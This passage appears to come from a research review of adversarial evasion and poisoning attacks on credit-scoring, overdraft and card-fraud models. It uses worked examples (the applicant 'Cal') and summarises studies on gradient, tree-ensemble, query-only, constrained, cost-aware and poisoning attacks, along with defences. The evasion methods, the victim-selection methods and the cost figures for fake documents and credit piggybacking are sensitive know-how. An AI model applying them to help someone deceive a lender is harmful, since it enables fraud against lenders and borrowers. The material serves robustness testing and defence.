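The budgets were large, however. He and colleagues scaled every numerical field from 0 to 1, and the success of FGSM, BIM and PGD most often levelled off at a budget of 0.3, or 30% of a field's range. On the census data, almost every record those three attacks produced was a statistical outlier, compared with 20% to 46% of records for DeepFool and 14% to 34% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. DeepFool had the best combination of success and inconspicuousness. Carlini and Wagner's attack made the smallest changes but often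 failed to alter the decision.

The benchmark's success formula counts every altered record that the model misclassifies, including those it misclassified before the alteration. The logistic regression for one physics dataset was only 64% accurate, so an attack that changed nothing would have a 36% success rate. This inflates success rates for weak models and may partly explain why random noise scored as high as 65.9%.

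He and colleagues also found a case in which a larger budget appeared to make a model safer. As the budget grew, BIM's success rate against one of the transformers fell from 100% to about 40% on one dataset and from about 35% to almost zero on another. This happened because BIM's steps were too long and overshot. With twice as many steps, each shorter, the success rate stayed high. Croce and Hein found the same weakness in tests on images.

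The results for FGSM conflict with those of Ballet and colleagues, who found that FGSM failed on every record in two credit datasets. The two studies used different data, networks and settings, so neither gives a general success rate for FGSM against credit models.

### Tree ensembles

Gradients are of no use against the tree ensembles that most of the banks in the European workshops use. Suppose the lender replaces its formula with three small trees and rejects an applicant when their outputs add up to 0 or more:

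- If utilisation is below 0.45, add −0.3; otherwise add 0.5.
- If income is below 0.52, add 0.3; otherwise add −0.4.
- If utilisation is below 0.35, add −0.5; otherwise add 0.2.

Cal, with an income of 0.4 and utilisation of 0.5, gets a total of 1.0. If he lowers his utilisation to 0.46, the total is still 1.0. Every slope is zero except at the thresholds, where the total jumps, so a gradient method doesn't know which way to go. The three trees divide all possible applicants into six regions:

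| Utilisation | Income below 0.52 | Income 0.52 or above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 or above | 1.0, reject | 0.3, reject |
| From 0.35 to just under 0.45 | 0.2, reject | −0.5, approve |
| Below 0.35 | −0.5, approve | −1.2, approve |

The best attack makes the smallest change that moves the record into a region with the wanted answer. Cal can lower his utilisation by just over 0.15, or he can lower it by just over 0.05 and raise his income by 0.12. Lowering utilisation alone makes the smaller total change, just over 0.15 rather than just over 0.17, but the combination changes no single feature by more than 0.12.

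A real ensemble can have far too many regions to list. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015, published 2016) showed in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* how to find the one that requires the smallest change to the record. They used a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and which general-purpose software can solve.

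The program has a yes-or-no variable for each test in the trees, such as "utilisation is below 0.45", and another for the end of each path. One set of constraints keeps the answers consistent, since utilisation below 0.35 must also be below 0.45. Another makes exactly one path active in each tree, the one that fits the answers. A final constraint requires the outputs of the active paths to add up to a total with the opposite sign from the original total. The software finds the record closest to the original that meets these constraints, using any of the distance measures in the earlier table.

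The final constraint determines which decision the attack produces. The total must be below 0 for an approval and 0 or more for a rejection. An untargeted attack on a correctly classified applicant uses whichever inequality reverses the current decision.

Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble. Researchers therefore set a time limit or accept an approximate answer. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, 2024) uses both the exact program and Veritas, a faster method that searches a graph built from the ends of the trees' paths.

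The exact program can also show that an attack is impossible. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains that if the software determines that the constraints have no solution, no alteration of that record will change the decision. A failed PGD search does not show this, because a better search might have succeeded.

Kantchelian and colleagues used the program to compare models that recognise handwritten digits. Boosted trees and random forests had competitive accuracy, but they could be fooled with smaller changes than any other model tested. Lacking a gradient therefore doesn't protect trees from an attacker who has a copy of them. Because the comparison used digits rather than loan applications, it doesn't show that a bank's trees would be easier to fool than a neural network.

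### When the only reply is yes or no

An outsider can still find the decision boundary by submitting altered records and checking when the decision changes. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on tabular models based on this idea.

The attack begins with expansion, in which the attacker makes random changes of increasing size until the decision changes, then keeps the last record with the old decision and the first with the new one. Suppose the lender rejects Cal when he tries an income of 0.45 and utilisation of 0.45, then approves him when he tries 0.50 and 0.40. The boundary must lie somewhere between those two applications.

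Next comes bisection, in which the attacker submits the midpoint and replaces whichever end has the same answer. Cal's midpoint is an income of 0.475 and utilisation of 0.425, which the lender rejects, so he now searches between that record and the approved one. Each query halves the gap, and ten queries reduce it about a thousandfold. In a final refinement, the attacker moves individual facts back towards their original values and keeps each move only if the record still passes a test:

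- Untargeted: accept the move if the model's answer is not the true label *y*.
- Targeted: accept the move if the model's answer is the wanted label *t*.

The targeted and untargeted tests are identical for Cal. Eli's original record already passes the untargeted test, because the model wrongly rejects him. Approving him doesn't fit the targeted definition, because approval is his true label and Kazoom and colleagues require the wanted label to differ from the true one. An attacker who only wants a loan would drop that requirement.

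The attack chooses which facts to change using SHAP, a method that estimates how much each fact contributed to a model's output. It is more likely to select influential facts, because changing them is more likely to affect the decision. LowProFool's weights, by contrast, are meant to avoid facts that a human reader would check.

Kazoom and colleagues tested the attack on credit-card approval data, with a maximum of ten iterations per record:

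| Model | Accuracy before attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 74.8% | 97.4% |
| Decision tree | 76.9% | 95.7% |
| Random forest | 80.9% | 95.9% |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 80.3% | 95.8% |
| CatBoost (gradient boosting) | 82.1% | 96.1% |
| TabPFN (tabular foundation model) | 78.4% | 96.8% |

For comparison, Kazoom and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Agarwal and Ratha that needed no access to the model's internals and succeeded on 60% of records against logistic regression and 32% against a decision tree. They also cite Ballet and colleagues for success rates of 79.8% with DeepFool and 96.8% with LowProFool. On the Australian credit data, Ballet and colleagues did report 96.8% for LowProFool, but they reported 100% for DeepFool.

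High success rates mean little without the size of the changes, which the published results don't include. Each step was 0.1, so if the facts ran from 0 to 1, ten steps could move one across its whole range. For each of the six models in the table, the searches averaged ten iterations, which was also the maximum, so none of them finished early.

The number of queries is also unclear. Kazoom and colleagues say the attack needs few queries, but they report iterations, and one iteration can involve several queries. Their theoretical analysis includes the queries for bisection and refinement but not those for calculating the SHAP values. An exact calculation considers every combination of known and unknown facts, which is 32,768 for 15 facts. Sampling reduces the number, but probably not enough for a loan applicant to submit them all. The attacker could instead calculate SHAP values from the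 model's internals or from a similar model, but would then rely on more than yes-or-no answers. The published results show that tabular models have reachable boundaries, but not whether an outsider could find them with a realistic number of applications.

### Attacking a substitute

An attacker can avoid most queries to the real model by developing the attack on a substitute model. To train the substitute, the attacker needs records like the lender's, with known outcomes or with labels obtained by querying the real model. Any of the methods above will then work on the substitute, because the attacker can see everything inside it. Ballet and colleagues suggest this as a way to use LowProFool without access to the target model, though they didn't test it.

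A very small change may get past the substitute but not the real lender. Suppose Cal's substitute has the formula 0.5 − 3*a* + 3*u* − 1.5*h*, which gives him 0.2, so it rejects him as the real lender does. DeepFool's shortest step raises his income and lowers his utilisation by about 0.033 each, which is enough to reach the substitute's cut-off, but his real *z* is still 0.23 and the lender rejects him. An FGSM step with the full budget of 0.1 takes him well past the substitute's cut-off and also lowers his real *z* to −0.1. The longer step succeeds because the substitute's weights, though wrong, have the right signs, so the step goes in roughly the right direction.

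Lindqvist's experiments with photographs give this some support. Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting that makes the altered input cross the boundary by a wider margin. Lindqvist created altered images on one network and tested them on a second, adversarially trained network, which classified 51% correctly at the minimum margin and 34% at a wide one. DeepFool was an exception, because its minimal changes reduced the second network's accuracy to 32%.

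Published transfer rates can overstate an attacker's chance of success. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of records that fool the real model, counting only those that already fooled the substitute. If an attack fools the substitute with 80% of records and has a transfer rate of 50%, the attacker can expect to fool the lender's real model with 40% of the original records.

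### Rewording a loan description

Some lenders also use what applicants write about themselves. Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, studied models that read the descriptions borrowers attach to loan requests on a peer-to-peer lending site. Small changes in wording that kept the meaning could substantially alter the models' outputs.

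An attack on text replaces words, so it has no numerical step of size ε. Its budget is the requirement that the new text mean the same as the old. Rewording has a clear advantage for an applicant over the other methods, which require Cal to misreport his income or card use, because a borrower can describe the same plans in different words without telling the lender anything untrue.

Schwab and Kriebel say that this sensitivity to wording can lead to mispriced loans and create risks for both borrowers and lenders. An honest applicant could pay more for a loan because of an unlucky choice of words, so the sensitivity is a defect in the model even if nobody exploits it.

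### Are targeted attacks harder?

With more than two classes, untargeted attacks should be easier than targeted ones because the attacker accepts more outcomes. With the same budget and a perfect search, an untargeted attack can never do worse than a targeted one.

Real searches are imperfect, and the published results disagree. Lindqvist reports that Carlini and Wagner considered targeted attacks stronger, while Kurakin and colleagues found them much weaker. In Lindqvist's own tests on photographs in ten classes, untargeted PGD reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 10.9%, while targeted PGD, with a wrong class picked at random as the target, reduced it to 44.9%. Some of the targeted results look doubtful, however. One version of Carlini and Wagner's attack left the network slightly more accurate, which suggests that the attack wasn't working properly.

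Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks on three sets of photographs with versions aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for their variant of PGD and in 29 of 32 for FAB. The largest gap was 12.5 percentage points, for a defence with a robust accuracy of 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. On handwritten digits, the untargeted versions usually did better.

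The two studies define success differently. Lindqvist's attacker had to reach one randomly chosen class. Croce and Hein counted an attack on a record as successful if any of the nine searches succeeded, so their goal was still untargeted, but they pursued it more thoroughly by aiming at each class in turn. The targeted search also had more attempts, because the untargeted one had only five random restarts. Reaching a particular wrong class is harder than reaching any wrong class, but trying each class in turn can be a better way to find an error.

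This dispute matters little for a yes-or-no model, because there is only one wrong answer to aim at. A random target, the easiest target and the hardest target are all the same. Croce and Hein's targeted loss can't be calculated for such a model, because its formula uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest this equivalence as one reason why 38 of the 61 tabular attacks in their review exist only in an untargeted form.

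Rounding can still make targeted and untargeted FGSM give different results. In the example, the slopes of the loss on "default" are those of *z* multiplied by *p* − 1, and the slopes of the loss on "repay" are those of *z* multiplied by *p*, where *p* is the probability of default. For Dee, *p* is 0.89, so the slopes on her true label, "default", are about an eighth as steep as those on the wanted label, "repay". If *z* were 20, a computer working at ordinary precision could round *p* to exactly 1. The slopes on the true label would then be zero, so untargeted FGSM would leave the record unchanged, while FGSM targeted at approval would still work.

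Croce and Hein showed this happening with untargeted PGD on an image classifier. Most of the slopes had vanished, and the attack was ineffective until they divided the model's raw scores by a constant, which did not change its decisions. Ballet and colleagues did not check for this effect, but it might explain why FGSM failed completely on two of their credit datasets. A tester can guard against it by also running the targeted version of the attack.

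Difficulty differs more between approvals and rejections, and the difference depends on where the lender sets the cut-off. With a budget of 0.1, Cal can get a loan if the cut-off is 0. At the stricter cut-off of −1.6, which suits the five-to-one cost ratio, nobody can get a loan with the same budget, because even Ana can lower her *z* only to −1.3.

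## How far do real limits on applicants weaken these attacks?

The searches described so far changed Cal's income and card utilisation as if he could set them himself. A real applicant has less freedom, because a payslip can contradict a stated income and the card issuer reports the balance. Because of limits like these, many attacks borrowed from image research fail to produce an application that a lender could receive. Attackers who build the limits into the search do much better in laboratory tests, but those tests often give them knowledge of the model, or repeated access to it, that an applicant would lack.

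### What counts as a small change?

In a photograph, every number is the brightness of a pixel, so a budget of 0.1 means about the same thing everywhere. In a table, its meaning depends on how the lender scaled each column. If incomes run from $0 to $200,000, a change of 0.1 is $20,000. If the lender adds one applicant who earns $1 million and rescales the column, the same 0.1 becomes $100,000 for Cal, whose own data hasn't changed.

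Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* that measuring an attack by straight-line distance or by the largest single change makes sense only when every fact is a number on a common scale. They prefer to count how many facts the attacker changed, because this is closer to the practical effort involved. But a count gives a new phone number the same weight as a forged diploma.

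Distance is also a poor guide to what an attacker would do. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2023) gives the example of a fraud detector that uses the amount of a payment and the device that sent it. There is no natural distance between an Android phone and an iPhone. And a fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and still gets it through gains much more, even though the change is large.

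### Which records are possible?

An applicant can misstate their income on the form, but they can't lengthen the credit history that a credit bureau reports. Researchers call the features an attacker can change or misreport "mutable", and hold the others fixed when searching for an attack.

Each fact also has a type and a range. The number of open accounts has to be a non-negative whole number, and home ownership has to be one of the options on the form. A gradient step can easily produce invalid values, such as 3.4 accounts or a home ownership value halfway between renting and owning.

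Facts also depend on each other. A borrower can't have more open accounts than accounts in total. On a standard loan, the monthly payment *I* follows from the amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *R* and the number of months *T*:

*I* = *L* · *R*(1 + *R*)^*T* / ((1 + *R*)^*T* − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% interest a month has a monthly payment of $332 over 36 months, or $222 over 60 months. An attack that changes the term to 60 months but leaves the payment at $332 produces an impossible record, which a simple arithmetic check would catch.

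A real applicant would rarely break this rule, because the lender's own software calculates the payment. It is harder for the applicant to predict what else a change will affect. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (Melo, 2023) describes this problem in card fraud, where models use features that summarise activity over time. Altering one payment can therefore change several of the model's inputs, including some the fraudster doesn't know about.

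Other dependencies are only tendencies; for example, a low earner can have a large mortgage, but few do. Itzhakev and colleagues use regression models to adjust dependent facts after each change, then check whether the altered record looks unusual within its new class. For example, Cal's long list of recent credit applications might be common among rejected applicants but unusual among approved ones.

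### When the new decision is correct

If Cal's utilisation falls from 0.5 to 0.35, his *z* drops to −0.05 and the lender approves him. Whether the approval is a mistake depends on how he lowered his utilisation.

If the applicant misreported his card balance, he is as likely to default as before, and the lender has made a false approval. As Eli's case showed, though, the lie doesn't harm the lender if the borrower repays. If he paid off part of the card from his salary, he owes less and may now be a good risk, so approving him may be correct. If he paid it off by borrowing from a relative who doesn't report to a credit bureau, every entry in his record is true, but he owes just as much as before.

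Researchers differ on whether an attack must leave the correct label unchanged. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023) assume that the label stays the same, as image researchers do, in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, an early version of their work on constrained attacks. Kireev and colleagues drop that requirement and treat any feasible change the attacker can afford as a threat. Neither approach establishes whether the newly approved borrower would repay. If an attack can reduce the loan amount, for example, some of its "successes" may be smaller loans that the borrower could afford.

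### A bank's overdraft system

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) tested a model that BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, was using to assess overdraft requests. The bank had run more than 400,000 requests through it over 30 months. The model was a random forest of 500 trees with an accuracy of 80%. It approved requests automatically and sent rejected ones to an employee, who could overrule it. A false approval would go through without a human check, and the researchers looked for attacks that turned rejections into approvals.

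Each request had 46 features, and a customer could influence 16 of them. The altered request also had to remain an overdraft, with a payment larger than the account balance.

The team first tried Papernot and colleagues' attack on decision trees, which flips individual tests in the trees until the decision changes. It changed the decision in 75% of cases, but none of the altered requests were valid. The team also added validity rules to Kantchelian and colleagues' exact search. On a public credit dataset with half as many features and simpler rules, this search found no valid record in 20 hours.

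They then wrote an evolutionary search called CoEvA2. It combines and mutates a population of altered requests and selects those that best meet four goals at once: changing the decision, obeying the rules, staying close to the original request and obtaining a large overdraft. The attacker needs to know how the bank represents a request but not what is inside the model. CoEvA2 found valid attacks for 8.45% of the real overdraft requests. After they retrained the model on the altered requests, the same attack failed under similar conditions.

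The fall from 75% to 8.45% is the most realistic indication of how much the limits matter, because the model, the customers and the rules were all real. But the two figures come from different search methods, so the fall may not be due to the limits alone, and a better search might have found more valid attacks.

### Building the rules into the search

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues generalized the idea in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021). A tester writes down the rules for a dataset, and software converts each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. For "open accounts cannot exceed total accounts", the penalty is max(0, open − total), so a record with six open accounts and five total accounts has a penalty of 1.

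Their first attack, C-PGD, adds the penalties to projected gradient descent. It looks for the altered record *x*′ that maximises

*J*(*x*′, *y*) − Σ penalty(*x*′, rule)

where *J* is again the loss and the sum covers the rules whose penalties suit a gradient method. After each step, a repair function corrects facts that break the remaining rules.

The second attack, MoEvA2, is an evolutionary search that jointly minimises the model's estimate of default, the distance from the original record and the total penalty. It starts from copies of the original, which already satisfies every rule. It uses only the model's score, so it also works on tree ensembles.

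Simonetto and colleagues tested both on 4,000 Lending Club loans that had ended in default. Lending Club had granted every loan in the data, although they describe this class as rejected applications. The attack therefore tests whether a model that flagged these borrowers could be made to pass them. It could change a loan's 47 inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, by a total straight-line distance of at most 0.2. For comparison, moving Cal's income and utilisation by 0.1 each is a distance of 0.14.

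| Model | Attack | Decision changed, ignoring the rules | Decision changed by a valid record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | PGD | 22.2% | 0% |
| Neural network | C-PGD | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Neural network | MoEvA2 | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Random forest | Papernot and colleagues' attack | 11.9% | 0% |
| Random forest | MoEvA2 | 61.8% | 41.5% |

The two attacks that ignored the rules never succeeded once the rules were enforced. Using a solver to move PGD's records to the nearest valid values didn't help, because the network then classified them correctly again. But the rules lowered MoEvA2's success rate by only 2 percentage points against the neural network and 20 against the forest.

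The models Simonetto and colleagues trained on Lending Club loans had an AUC of about 0.72, compared with more than 0.90 for those Niewzwaag and colleagues trained on loans from the same lender. Simonetto and colleagues removed all information that was unavailable when the borrower applied. They warn that most prepared versions of the Lending Club data leak information about the outcome, which makes prediction trivial. Such leaks may explain the unusually high scores in other studies.

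Because rules hinder attackers, Simonetto and colleagues also added artificial ones. They took pairs of influential mutable features and gave the model an extra yes-or-no input for each pair, which is "yes" when exactly one of the two features is at or above its average. An attacker who moves one feature across its average must also update the extra input. Even though the attacker knew about these inputs, MoEvA2's success rate fell from 97.5% to 80.4% against the neural network and from 41.5% to 19.7% against the forest. Retraining the forest on attacked records worked better, reducing the rate to 3.9%, and the two defences together reduced it to below 1%.

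### Combining the two searches

Gradient attacks are faster than evolutionary search but find fewer valid records. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines the two in an attack called CAA. CAA first applies CAPGD, an improved gradient method, to every record, then runs evolutionary search only on the records where CAPGD failed. This makes it up to five times faster than using evolutionary search throughout.

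CAPGD uses Croce and Hein's adaptive step sizes. It starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, so that it is less likely to get stuck among invalid records. After each step, it recalculates any value that a formula determines, such as the monthly payment.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) then used CAA to compare more than 200 models on five datasets, with a public leaderboard. The table combines the two papers' results for five kinds of neural network on Lending Club data, with a budget of 0.5. The researchers attack only defaulters whom the model had flagged and count those it missed as errors, so the "robust accuracy" they report is default recall.

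| Network | No attack | CAPGD | Evolutionary search | CAA | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 69.5% | 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% | 65.5% | 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

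Without an attack, the five networks are within about three percentage points of each other. Under CAA, STG still flags more than half of all defaulters, while RLN flags none. A lender comparing the networks on ordinary test results would not see this difference.

Adversarial training, here using records altered by PGD, protected TabTransformer and RLN but made two of the other networks unusable. The retrained TabNet approves every defaulter even without an attack, so no attack can make it approve more of them.

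The researchers also ran LowProFool, the attack designed to avoid a loan officer's attention. Ballet and colleagues had reported a 94% success rate for it on Lending Club data, without checking whether the altered records obeyed rules that link one fact to another. When the researchers required altered records to be valid, LowProFool lowered default recall by 0.3 percentage points on TabTransformer and had no effect on the other four networks. The two studies prepared the data differently, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

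A tester who ignores the rules can overestimate or underestimate the danger. Counting every changed decision exaggerates it, as with the 75% in the overdraft study. A tester who runs an ordinary attack and then discards the invalid records may find no successes and conclude that the model is safe, even though a search designed to follow the rules would have succeeded. In *TabularBench*, a normally trained network's resistance to unconstrained attacks did not predict its resistance to valid ones.

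Attacks that respect the limits on applicants can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's strength. In the 2023 version of the CAA work, C-PGD reduced RLN's default recall on Lending Club data to 1.9%. In the 2024 version, with the same type of network and the same budget, C-PGD left recall unchanged at 68.3%. The combined attack reduced recall almost to zero both times, which is a good reason to test with several methods.

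The attacker's knowledge of the rules mattered more than access to the model. Simonetto and colleagues tested attackers who had never seen the lender's model or its training data and instead used a substitute model trained on similar loans. Those who knew the rules could fool normally trained Lending Club networks, while those who didn't failed completely. Some rules, such as the payment formula, are public. Others involve features that a bank calculates internally, which an outsider would have to guess.

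*TabularBench* includes no tree ensembles. The closest evidence for those models is MoEvA2's 41.5% success rate against a random forest trained on Lending Club data and CoEvA2's 8.45% against the overdraft system. The second figure comes from a real bank, but a lender could not apply either rate to its own model.

### Paying for each change

Validity rules separate possible records from impossible ones, but they don't show which possible changes are worth making. Kireev and colleagues replace the distance budget with money. Changing record *x* to *x*′ costs the attacker *c*(*x*, *x*′), which is the sum of the costs of changing each fact, and a successful attack brings a gain *g*(*x*). The attacker's profit, or utility, is

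*u* = *g*(*x*) − *c*(*x*, *x*′)

Kireev and colleagues study two main kinds of attacker. A cost-bounded attacker accepts any change that alters the decision and costs at most a fixed amount ε. A utility-bounded attacker requires a profit of at least τ, so can spend up to *g*(*x*) − τ on each record. They also tried an attacker who maximises profit within a fixed budget, and the results were close to those for the cost-bounded attacker.

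To find an attack, they treat every possible record as a point on a graph and link two points when the records differ in one fact. The search moves from point to point, each time choosing the change that shifts the model's score the most per dollar:

(*f*(new record) − *f*(current record)) / cost of the change

Here *f* is the model's score for the decision the attacker wants. Suppose lowering utilisation by 0.05 costs Cal $50 and raising his stated income by 0.05 costs $100. The utilisation change lowers his *z* by 0.15 and the income change lowers it by 0.10, so the search picks utilisation. After three such steps, Cal has spent $150, his *z* is −0.05, and he gets the loan.

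This greedy method keeps only one candidate at a time, but keeping 10 or 100 gave no better results. Against every model tested, the median attack cost the same as the cheapest possible one, although a few cost over 100 times as much. The search needs the model's score at every step and can take thousands of queries.

Kireev and colleagues chose three datasets and estimated what each change would cost, partly from prices on darknet markets:

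| Dataset | Records | Attacker's gain | Examples of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwitterBot | 3,400 accounts, human or automated | Number of followers | $0.025 for one more like per tweet |
| IEEECIS | About 600,000 card payments | Amount of the payment | $0.10 for a device type, $0.20 for an email domain, $20 for a card type |
| HomeCredit | About 300,000 loan applicants | Amount of the loan | $0.10 for the hour of application, $10 for a phone number, $1,000 for a fake diploma |

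For HomeCredit, the researchers also put a price on improving an outside credit score. They base it on "piggybacking", in which the buyer pays someone with a good score to share a credit account. They assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the buyer's score halfway to the maximum of 1, so going from *x* to *x*′ costs $10,000 × log₂((1 − *x*) / (1 − *x*′)). Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs $10,000, as does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95.

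Averaged over logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and TabNet, the search succeeded on 68% of correctly classified card payments when the attacker had unlimited money. With a limit of $10, which rules out buying a new card, it still succeeded on 45%. Those attacks changed only the device type and the email domain, and cost at most $0.30. On TwitterBot, the success rate fell from 87% with unlimited money to 22% when the gain from each attack had to cover its cost. Economic limits therefore reduced success much more where the gains were small than where the decisive changes were cheap.

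The average profit per successful attack on HomeCredit was between $400,000 and $600,000, mostly because the calculation counts the whole loan as gain. That fits a fraudster who plans to disappear, but not someone like Eli who intends to repay. The researchers suggest that an attacker could also subtract an allowance for the risk of being caught. In lending, that allowance could be large, because a failed attempt may leave a false document with the applicant's name on it.

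### A defence that follows the money

Kireev and colleagues' defence is adversarial training with the same cost model. Searching the graph for every training record would take too long, so they treat categories as if they were continuous and use projected gradient descent, with a budget in dollars. The approximation never charges more than the real cost, so everything the attacker can afford is within the range that training covers. Against a profit-seeking attacker, each record gets its own budget:

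ε(*x*) = max(0, *g*(*x*) − τ)

The model therefore trains against larger changes on more valuable records. On HomeCredit, training against attackers who wanted at least $1 million reduced attack success by 40% without reducing accuracy. These models also resisted attackers with a fixed budget. Training with the same budget for every record gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers on HomeCredit, and in some settings it increased their profit.

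The simplest alternative is to drop every feature the attacker could change. On TwitterBot, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%, so nothing more elaborate was needed. On HomeCredit, where the researchers assumed attackers could change 28 of the 33 features, accuracy fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above guessing.

The defence depends on the lender's estimate of the attacker's costs. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because a model that withstands an attacker with low costs will also withstand one with higher costs. But if the estimate is too high, the model will be weak against attacks that the lender thought attackers couldn't afford. Results were also less consistent when fraudsters could increase their gain by raising the payment amount.

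### Choosing whom to attack

When records differ in cost and value, the attacker also has to choose which ones to use. At the prices above, Dee needs 15 steps and $750 to get a loan, while Cal needs only $150. If each loan is worth $1,000 to the attacker, Cal's application yields $850 and Dee's yields $250. If Dee's loan is worth $10,000 instead, her application yields $9,250 and is a much better choice than Cal's, even though she is far from the cut-off and a distance-based test would rate her as hard to attack.

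Only some attackers can choose which account to attack. An ordinary customer of BGL BNP Paribas has one account, and for most customers CoEvA2 found no valid attack. A criminal with access to many accounts could look for the vulnerable 8.45% and ignore the rest, so the average success rate badly understates the danger from that attacker.

Because fraud is rare, a bank might flag any payment with a fraud probability above 10%. A standard attack on a two-class model assumes a cut-off of 50%, so it could stop after lowering the probability to 40%, and the bank would still flag the payment. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, adapted query-based attacks to imbalanced fraud data with custom cut-offs. They also restricted the search to editable facts and valid values. Itzhakev and colleagues note that Cartella and colleagues did not test whether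 the altered facts were consistent with each other.

Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) study in *FRAUDability* how a fraudster could choose which accounts to target. They assume that the fraudster has already taken over some accounts, perhaps with malware that steals banking passwords, and can watch their activity. The fraudster trains a substitute fraud detector on this activity, inserts simulated fraudulent purchases into each user's history and records how much money gets past the detector. The fraudster then trains a second model to predict that amount from a user's spending habits. Its prediction for a new user is the "fraudability score".

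The researchers tested the method on more than three million purchases by over 500,000 users of an online shopping platform. They compared attacks on high-scoring users with attacks on users picked at random:

| How the fraudster designed the purchases | Increase in success rate | Increase in money stolen |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58% | 166% |
| With an adversarial attack | 19% | 30% |

The abstract gives a different figure, a 54% increase in profit. Choosing the right victims helped in all of these results, and most when the purchases were crude. A fraudster with no skill at disguising payments could therefore gain a lot just by choosing victims well. The substitute and the platform's simulated detector had the same design, which favoured the attacker.

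A bank can calculate the same scores for its own customers. Doytshman and colleagues suggest that it could require a second proof of identity for purchases on high-scoring accounts, or set a stricter cut-off for them.

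## How can corrupted training data cause general failure or one chosen decision?

If an attacker poisons the lender's training data, Cal can file a truthful application and still get a loan that he will not repay.

### A problem inside a problem

Suppose 40 of a lender's 10,000 past loans went to people who closely resemble Cal, and 24 of those 40 borrowers defaulted. The lender uses a simple model that takes the group's default rate, 60%, as Cal's probability of default. An attacker who wants Cal approved has to bring that figure below 50%. Adding nine false records of similar people who repaid is enough, because 24 defaults in 49 loans is 49%. Relabelling five of the defaults as repaid also works, because it leaves 19 defaults in 40 loans. Either way, the attacker falsifies less than 0.1% of the data, and nobody outside Cal's group gets a different decision.

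A logistic regression is harder to corrupt this precisely, because it applies the same weights to every applicant. Suppose false records lower the constant in the example formula from 0.5 to 0.09. Cal's *z* falls from 0.4 to −0.01 and he gets his loan, but so does everyone else whose *z* was between 0 and 0.41.

In both cases the attacker chooses records, the lender trains on them, and only the trained model shows whether the attack worked. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. Let *D* be the lender's genuine records, *P* the attacker's records and θ the model's weights. The inner problem is the lender's ordinary training:

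θ*(*P*) = the θ that minimises *L*(*D* ∪ *P*, θ)

*L* is the loss over all the records together, usually with a penalty for large weights. The outer problem is the attacker's:

- General failure: choose *P* to maximise the loss of θ*(*P*) on a set of genuine records with their true labels.
- One chosen record: choose *P* to minimise the loss of θ*(*P*) on that record with the label the attacker wants.

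Poisoning attacks that cause general failure and those that change one chosen decision differ only in the outer objective, which is what the attacker optimises. The lender trains the model the same way in either case, and the attacker can use the same search method for both. To attack a group, the attacker maximises the model's loss on that group's genuine records.

The search can follow a gradient, as test-time attacks do, but a false record affects the outer objective only through the weights. For a model with one weight and a false record with one entry *x*, the slope of the outer objective *W* is

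d*W*/d*x* = (d*W*/dθ) · (dθ*/d*x*), with dθ*/d*x* = −(∂²*L*/∂*x*∂θ) / (∂²*L*/∂θ²)

The second formula holds because the slope of *L* with respect to θ is zero once training has finished and must stay zero as *x* changes. The more sharply *L* curves around the trained weight, the less a false record can move that weight. With many weights, matrices replace the fractions. The calculation is exact for linear and logistic regression, while neural networks require approximations.

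### Making the whole model worse

Jagielski and colleagues tried to cause general failure in linear regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. One of their three datasets came from Lending Club, and the model predicted a loan's interest rate. Their attack copies random training records, changes each copy's outcome to the opposite end of the scale, and adjusts the copies by following the gradient. False records made up 4% to 20% of the training data.

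The table shows the mean squared error on loan data for LASSO, a form of linear regression that can drop unhelpful features. Interest rates range from 0 to 1.

| Share of false records | 12% | 16% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack, adapted from classification | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Best version of the new attack | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

An error of 0.038 corresponds to a typical miss of about 19% of the scale, or about four percentage points if the lender's rates ran from 5% to 25%.

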